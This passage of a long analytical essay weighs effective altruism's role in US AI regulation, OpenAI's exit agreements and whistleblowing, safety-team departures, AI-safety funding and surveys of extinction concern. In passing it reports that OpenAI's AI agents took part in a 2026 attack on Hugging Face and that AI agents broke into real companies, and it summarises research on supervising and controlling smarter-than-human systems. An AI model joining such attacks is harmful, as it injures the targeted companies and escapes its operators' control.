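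Anthropic's gift also makes its motives harder to judge, because it helps to elect the candidates who will decide what the company must disclose. A company would make the same donation whether it wanted stricter rules for its whole industry or rules written to suit itself.

Some campaigning has been less open. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, published by the cryptocurrency news site Protos, reported that the group Irreplaceable was paying student organisers $2,000 a week to plan walkouts and had not named its donors. One of the group's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. The article quotes a sceptic who calls this astroturfing, or fake grassroots campaigning. Paying organisers is normal in politics, but a campaign that wants AI companies to be more transparent should say who funds it.

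### Washington against the states

The largest threat to the state laws is federal preemption, where a national law or rule overrides them. The industry argues, reasonably, that companies operating nationwide would rather follow one rule than fifty. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

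Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried other ways to override them, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes in order.

- In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it considers onerous.
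- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

Colorado had already replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are narrower than Colorado's original law, which may be why they have survived better.

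In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national framework that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The act would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

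Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require companies to disclose work in which AI helps build its successors, and to submit that work to audits. More than two dozen House members from both parties have started a caucus on AI safety. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, now a senator-elect, told a panel on 1 December that he will bring back his Utah bill.

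If Trahan's bill passes in that form, it will restore at the national level something like the outside audits that California lost with SB 1047. But the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and 259 in the House, where overriding a veto takes 290, so Trahan will need Republican votes. The president has spent the autumn telling Republicans that the danger is a hoax.

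## Insider testimony: departures and whistleblowing at OpenAI

A law that makes AI companies disclose dangers works only if someone notices when a company fails to, and employees are best placed to notice. Defenders of EA claim insider accountability as one of its benefits. OpenAI is a good test of this claim because it hired many people who feared a catastrophe and lost many of them in 2024. Their departures changed the company's contracts and some of the rules on whistleblowing, but did much less for the safety work they left behind.

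### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged that such systems could cause human extinction and might arrive within the decade. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then scale up its work with huge amounts of computing power. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. OpenAI allotted the project four years and "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

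The team did produce some research. In December 2023 it published an experiment that imitated people supervising something smarter than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 ended up much better than the weaker model, though well short of its full ability.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team got nothing close to the promised 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with it. The company's leaders also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions.

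Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. On an even spread, the team would have been due only about 4% after ten months. In the announcement, OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem, not the team, and said it expected other teams to contribute. So a total far below 20% in May 2024 doesn't prove a breach. The refused requests are better evidence, because a company that planned to catch up later had little reason to keep refusing a team that was short of chips. The promise was also getting easier to keep. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, to pick an illustrative rate, 20% of the July 2023 stock would have been 10% of the stock a year later and 5% the year after that.

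Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources agreed with Leike that the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model.

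In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought that putting safety researchers inside the main research division might help, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Researchers who work with the people building a model can see its problems earlier. But they also report to managers whose main job is to make the next model better, which is what critics had complained about.

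### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose the equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

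Vox described the agreement on 17 May, the day Leike published his criticism. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Vox's estimate that a leaver's shares were "likely worth millions of dollars". Altman replied that he hadn't known about the provision, that he was embarrassed by it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. A few days later Vox published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporting alongside Altman's reply. Altman may have signed without reading closely, but somebody at the company had designed the terms and used them for years.

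OpenAI then told former staff they were free to criticise it unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Outsiders had trouble telling who was still bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* borrowed an idea from websites that state they have never received a secret warrant and take the statement down if one arrives. If former employees who were free to speak said so publicly, readers could guess that the silent ones might not be. The agreements had covered hundreds of people, and few had confirmed their release by then.

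On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI don't yet involve breaking a law. They asked the companies for four things.

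- No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no financial penalties for it.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
- A culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the claims accompanying the letter thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but according to the *New York Times*, the company later said it had run small trials of an early GPT-4 without waiting for the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The signers said their contracts forbade them from saying more, which was a reasonable explanation, but it meant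 readers had to take much of the letter on trust.

In July, unnamed whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential. Securities rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. The complaint got a senator's attention but doesn't seem to have led to a public penalty.

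### Who had links to the movement

The people in this story had very different degrees of connection to EA.

| Person | Part in events | Known link to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign, helped to organise the letter | Earlier job at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an EA research group |
| William Saunders | Left the Superalignment team, signed the letter, testified to the Senate | Earlier job at Ought, which had money from Open Philanthropy |
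| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Warned the board about security, then lost his job | Earlier job at the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's EA grantmaker |
| Jan Leike | Resigned and criticised OpenAI | Short research post at Bostrom's institute in Oxford |
| Miles Brundage | Left in October 2024, later criticised OpenAI | Research post at the same institute |
| Page Hedley | Campaigned against the restructuring | Speaker at an EA conference, director at an EA grantmaker |
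| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment, resigned | None publicly known |

Past jobs are fairly good evidence that someone knew effective altruism's arguments, but weak evidence that those arguments led them to speak out. Leike and Brundage might have said the same things if they had never worked in Oxford. Sutskever had no known link to the movement, yet he co-led the safety team and voted to dismiss Altman.

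The case that effective altruism made a large counterfactual difference is strongest for the exit agreements. Hundreds of people had left OpenAI, and most of those bound by the terms had kept quiet about them. The man who refused had worked for an EA research group, and Kelsey Piper, who broke the story at Vox, had founded Stanford's EA student group. Somebody else would probably have exposed the terms eventually, since so many people had seen them, but the silence until then suggests that it could have taken years. That silence is also mildly embarrassing for the movement, because some of the people who signed and kept quiet were presumably in it.

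### What changed

The changes can be dated, though the insiders don't deserve equal credit for all of them.

- In May 2024 OpenAI released most former staff from the ban on criticism and stopped threatening their vested shares.
- In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar bans. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the company was removing them and that anyone who had signed could raise safety concerns. Anthropic's agreements put severance pay at risk, not vested shares, so the pressure to sign was weaker than at OpenAI.
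- In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which sets out how employees can report problems, including to regulators.
- In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator with no known EA links, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress.
- In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act.
- In January 2026 California's SB 53 took effect, with protections for some employees who report catastrophic risks and a duty on large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

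The first change came within a week of the Vox report and has no other plausible cause. The second came soon after, following questions from the same online community that had been discussing OpenAI. The evidence that the OpenAI affair led to the laws is weaker. When the California Senate first passed SB 53, the bill consisted mostly of whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power, and legislators added the disclosure rules later. The affair had made whistleblower protection a familiar issue, but such protection is popular with both parties, and a similar clause might have passed anyway.

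The Californian protections are also narrow. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. An engineer who trains models may fall outside the law, and so does anyone who goes to a newspaper. The letter's fourth request, protection for going public as a last resort, therefore still depends mostly on the companies' goodwill.

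Outsiders now at least check how AI companies handle whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey of AI companies asked 16 questions about it, more than on any other subject. Its graders thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but they also found that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### The dispute over OpenAI's structure

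Former staff also opposed a restructuring, proposed by OpenAI in December 2024, that would have ended the non-profit board's control of the business. The following April, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that the non-profit's control was essential to its mission. In a separate open letter, Hedley and others urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring.

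On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control after all. It credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and the officials' legal power over the non-profit was probably decisive. But officials need arguments and evidence, and former employees could describe what OpenAI had told staff when recruiting them. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, the non-profit kept the power to appoint the new company's board but held only about a quarter of its shares.

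Insiders' claims faced their toughest examination in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where hostile lawyers questioned witnesses under oath. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused the company of enriching investors at the non-profit's expense and of neglecting safety. According to CTV News, his lawyer reminded the jury that several witnesses had questioned Altman's candour or called him a liar. The court never ruled on whether those witnesses were right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims.

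### The price of leaving

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers. Thezvi's *OpenAI* listed seven who had left in the six months to May 2024, including Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both reportedly fired for leaking information. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had gone by August, based on Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of some 30 remained.

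Some of this work moved to Anthropic, which Leike joined before the end of May, taking his research agenda with him. That may have been good for Anthropic and for the field, but OpenAI was then the market leader, and it had lost the people who knew its models best. Kahn's sources thought that the Superalignment team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever stopped coming to work. An advocate inside a company can keep asking for computing power long after the embarrassment of a resignation may have faded. But Sutskever's influence hadn't got the team its 20%, so the people who left may not have given up much.

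In September 2024, OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It disbanded the team early in 2026 and moved the seven members to other work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team was small and its work was less technical than the Superalignment team's, but it was the second team with "alignment" in its name to be disbanded within two years. Platformer's editor discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

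People who resign are unhappier than those who stay, so their accounts probably make a company look worse than the average employee's would. But until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts biased the public record the other way, because only former staff who criticized the company risked their savings. Silence at other companies with strict contracts is just as hard to interpret.

Specific claims are also hard to check. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. If true, that was a serious security failure, but nobody outside the company could confirm it. Aschenbrenner says his memo to the board about weak security contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. Both sides have reasons to describe events in their own favor, and the documents that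 would settle the dispute are private.

Claims about public events hold up better because anyone can check them against the published record. In March 2025 Brundage, who had led work on OpenAI's readiness for highly capable AI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had attributed its slow release of GPT-2 to outdated and excessive caution, and he replied that the staged release was the same step-by-step approach the company now recommended. Robert Trager, who later helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that it was strange for OpenAI to say it would rely less on theory when it could use every tool available.

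The same testimony can also appear more than once. In June 2025 two watchdog groups compiled years of complaints about Altman's leadership and OpenAI's safety record (Fortune, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report*, 2025). Much of the material was already public. Such a collection of insider criticism is useful for reference, but it contains fewer independent witnesses than its length suggests.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

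If safety-minded staff hold AI companies to account, we would also expect them to do so at a company with strong EA links, such as Anthropic. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the lead researcher on Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, resigned with a public letter. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. More than seven million people saw the letter. It gave no examples, so it does not show that his departure was connected to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause about two weeks later.

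Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September had a far larger audience. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

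Coxon's criticism was milder than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't call the safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure, because researchers who see the danger keep going in the belief that a rival would go faster if they stopped. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his *Wall Street Journal* interview, reported that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

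Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added two details that affect how much weight his statement deserves. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but predicted that a company under pressure eventually would. His statement is therefore an informed forecast, which is a different kind of evidence from Leike's complaint that his own team had not received chips it asked for.

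The more revealing testimony came from Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. He replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and wrote that although the company was trying its best, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He said this publicly, against his employer's interest, about his own field. Critics can answer that such candour does Anthropic little harm if it keeps building, and Stanciuc described the result as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone.

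Opponents of EA saw Coxon's announcement as a plot. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to EA, pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that his account was less than a week old and had no followers. Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked on California's AI bills, were among the first to share the post. The timing does show planning, but newspapers often agree to hold an interview until an announcement, and it makes sense for someone to tell sympathetic people before announcing something. The article traces EA ties for many people around Coxon but none for Coxon himself. It also applies the EA label too loosely, counting Steven Adler partly because he worked with an institute founded by Jason Crawford, who is better known for promoting faster technological progress.

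The events the article describes are still relevant to the defenders' case. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to speak about OpenAI in 2024, and two years later he helped a stranger's warning about Anthropic reach Congress, where 27 members shared it. Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned. Anthropic had already paused some of its work in August, so the resignation may have affected only the timing of his call.

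## Surveys and counts: the growth of the field and of public concern

More than 100 million people saw Jacob Coxon's resignation posts overnight. Ten years earlier, hardly anyone outside a small circle would have known what he was talking about. Defenders of effective altruism (EA) credit the movement with much of this change, because its donors paid for most of the early research on AI risk and its members spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Counts of money and staff can test the claim about funding fairly well. Surveys are weaker evidence that EA members spread the idea, because they record what people believe but rarely why.

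### Money

The fullest academic study of philanthropy on extreme AI risk is by Campos and Schiff. Campos works in the field himself, as the founder of SaferAI. The study puts Open Philanthropy's total grants for AI risk at $330 million by 2023. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gives more than that in a year. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

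The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, gives estimates for the other funders.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
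| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $30 million | Mixed |

The rows add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many of the figures are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview, for example, is its total for the first half of the year, doubled. Some money appears twice because one funder often gives through another. The figure for Tallinn's fund is one of the more reliable ones, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a separate tally of its 89 grantees, gives a total of about $34 million.

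EA-linked money built much of this field. Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 total, and few others were willing to fund such work a decade ago. The movement's share is now falling. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but it planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on health, jobs, safety and other causes. An extra dollar from an EA donor therefore probably makes less difference than it did in 2016, though the new funders have a field to give to partly because of earlier EA funding.

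The growth also ties safety work more closely to the AI companies' fortunes. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, and they had already moved it into a non-profit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their valuations. Anthropic has since listed. Its seven co-founders, each worth more than $20 billion, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which comes to over $112 billion. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety, but 2% would exceed the table's total for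 2026.

Funding for AI safety is still small compared with the money going into AI. Anthropic raised about $107 billion in its listing and the accompanying private sale, roughly 60 times what all these funders expect to give in 2026. If the estimates hold, the funders' total will have grown a little over threefold in a year. Todd estimated the frontier companies' combined revenue growth at eightfold a year over the same period.

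### People

The forum post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* is the source of the usual estimate for 2022, about 300 people working on technical AI safety and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. 80,000 Hours also used 300, but a commenter on the post could trace that number only to the AI Watch database, so the agreement may not be much evidence that the figure is right.

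The same researcher updated the 2022 estimate in September 2025. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, looked at their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The total was about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

Readers found both omissions and overcounting in the list. It leaves out several Chinese groups and many academics who research safety but don't work for a safety organisation. It also counts all 25 staff at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter work on advanced AI. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of people working on alignment alone at a few thousand, so the published figures differ by a factor of two or more.

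The companies have grown much faster than the safety field. The technical safety workforce grew by about 21% a year on a curve fitted to the years since 2010, while OpenAI's headcount grew by nearly 80% a year from 2021 to 2025, from about 300 to about 3,000. By then OpenAI employed nearly three times as many people as the whole safety field on the count above. Anthropic had around 160 staff in 2023 and has 5,300 now. Not all of these employees work on making models more capable, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that safety work has been catching up.

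Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving says it sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the groups it funds to spend more on computing power and pay higher salaries. This may help them compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for researchers, but it also means that doubling the budget won't double the research, even if training programmes such as MATS keep their graduates in the field.

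### How extinction became a mainstream worry

Some AI researchers took the risk of extinction seriously before the public did. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group with EA funding, asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. The median answer was 5%. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes this figure as a frequently cited fact in the debate.

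AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, and the median estimate among 2,778 researchers was again 5%. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the median was the same before and after ChatGPT, which suggests that many experts already had this worry and that ChatGPT mainly made it easier to voice.

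Three events in the spring of 2023 brought the subject into the news, according to Campos and Schiff.

- In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the strongest models. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it.
- In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google and began to warn of the dangers.
- At the end of May the Center for AI Safety released a single sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of professors.

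EA's part in these events varied. The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute has closer ties to Tallinn and the rationalists, and Hinton has no known link to the movement. The Center wrote the one-sentence statement on AI risk, but the statement was influential because of the people who signed it.

By autumn, the question had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. At the Bletchley summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm.

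In 2026 the concern spread among the people who build AI. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. Amodei published a similarly titled essay more than six weeks after the letter. In September Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

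A "moderate" risk could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so the poll can't be compared with the 5% from AI Impacts. The poll also doesn't measure how much people care, since someone can agree that AI might end the world and still vote based on food prices.

### ChatGPT, incidents or effective altruism?

ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for the growth of public concern. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) think that it drew interest and investment to generative AI, and that worry about extinction followed. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, though the question was about AI in daily life, not extinction.

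The movement's strategy also makes it an unlikely cause of widespread public concern before 2023. Campos and Schiff describe the sector as an elite-led project that worked through laboratories, universities and officials, and turned to public campaigning only after ChatGPT. If years of EA spending had persuaded the public directly, opinion should have moved sooner. The 2026 rise in concern also followed events such as AI agents breaking into real companies.

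EA has a better claim to have helped build the field before ChatGPT. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in a comment on Koehler's essay that when he started in 2020, "it felt like EA was necessary just to get people thinking about these issues". He is describing his own employer's work, but his account fits the funding record. When ChatGPT arrived, journalists and ministers who wanted somebody to explain the danger found groups with arguments and proposals ready.

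Without EA, the public would probably have become alarmed at about the same time, but might have focused on jobs, fake images and cheating in schools. Yudkowsky, Russell and Hinton would still have raised the risk of extinction. EA money probably increased the number of people who could turn the worry into research, tests and draft laws within months.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

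If the movement did help to put extinction on the agenda, it may have displaced other concerns. *Nature* made this charge in a June 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now. Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into two steps. First, talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, give technology executives control of the policy debate and draw politicians towards future dangers. Second, those effects are supposed to take attention away from harms such as biased decisions, false information and lost privacy.

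The researchers find both steps weak. They see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment, and they point out that more money for AI could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did academics, politicians and campaigners with no company to protect. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the argument without trusting him.

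Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

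| Study | Participants | Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Their impact seemed smaller by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and their likelihood greater by 0.36 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No reliable change |

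The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the May study. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of significance. It didn't reappear in the larger June study, where people also rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones.

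This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or fake news. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the researchers measured only immediate reactions. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose among them.

### Attitudes and policy attention

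The critics' better argument is about that choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people mistake AI for something human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates the effects of automated decisions, makes the fullest case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks matter but object to the arithmetic. A policy with a 1% chance of saving a trillion future people has an expected value of 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. By that measure it outweighs any present injustice, however speculative the 1%. They add that guesses about an unprecedented event are not probabilities in the way the odds of a coin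 toss are, and that the calculation leaves out rights, which even a very large benefit elsewhere shouldn't override.

This criticism works against people who base their priorities on the far future, as many effective altruists do. It works less well against someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. That implies an expected toll of more than 800 million people alive today, so his case doesn't depend on future generations. The disagreement with him is about whether his estimate is right, and no method exists for settling it.

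Müller and Spielkamp also argue that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it lets them look responsible without threatening their profits. That was a fair description of much of the debate in 2023. It fits 2026 less well, now that people who fear extinction are demanding limits on training and Anthropic has delayed a model.

One example given for the claim about access is a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The senators' work led to recommendations but not to a law, and the example doesn't show what Katz changed.

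The difference in resources is easier to document. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports work on AI in areas such as health, migration and consumer rights, gave out €2.4 million in new grants in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed more than a hundred times as much to AI safety that year, though the European fund is only one part of its field.

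Moskovitz and Tuna's other large causes are global health and farm animals, so if they had never heard of AI risk, this money would more likely have bought malaria nets than studies of algorithmic bias. Concern about catastrophe could still draw attention away from other AI harms, because legislatures have limited time. But there is little evidence that this happened, since very few of the 131 state AI laws of 2025 seem to have been about catastrophe. The critics' case is strongest for elite venues such as the Bletchley summit, where the hosts chose a narrow agenda and a short guest list.

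### A coordinated campaign?

The Stanford Review makes a harsher accusation than distraction, claiming that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown of AI. The article documents many connections and draws an inference from each.

| Event in 2026 | What the article documents | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Two bills in Congress, 23 July | Anthropic gave money to both sponsors, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | The network helped to prompt the bills |
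| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter, and some of their leaders or donors have EA or rationalist ties | Effective altruists orchestrated the staff's protest |
| Report on the attack, 26 August | METR and Redwood wrote it, and its lead investigators had worked for EA-linked groups | It prepared the ground for what followed |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | He had arranged an interview in advance, and EA-linked people shared his posts at once | It was one stage of a plan |
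| Amodei's essay, 12 September | It came four days later, and rival chief executives endorsed it within hours | It completed the plan |

Most of the connections are real, though some are loose. The article describes Tallinn as leading the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Max Tegmark. It also counts Steven Adler's donation to a fund that Anthropic supports as a connection, although Adler is one of Anthropic's harsher critics.

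The article's main evidence of coordination is that safety groups share funders, but this is weak support. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants for AI safety in 2025 and supplied most of the field's money, so two safety groups picked at random would quite likely share a funder even if they had never spoken. The better criticism is that depending so heavily on one donor encourages people to think alike. Campos and Schiff report a similar complaint, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

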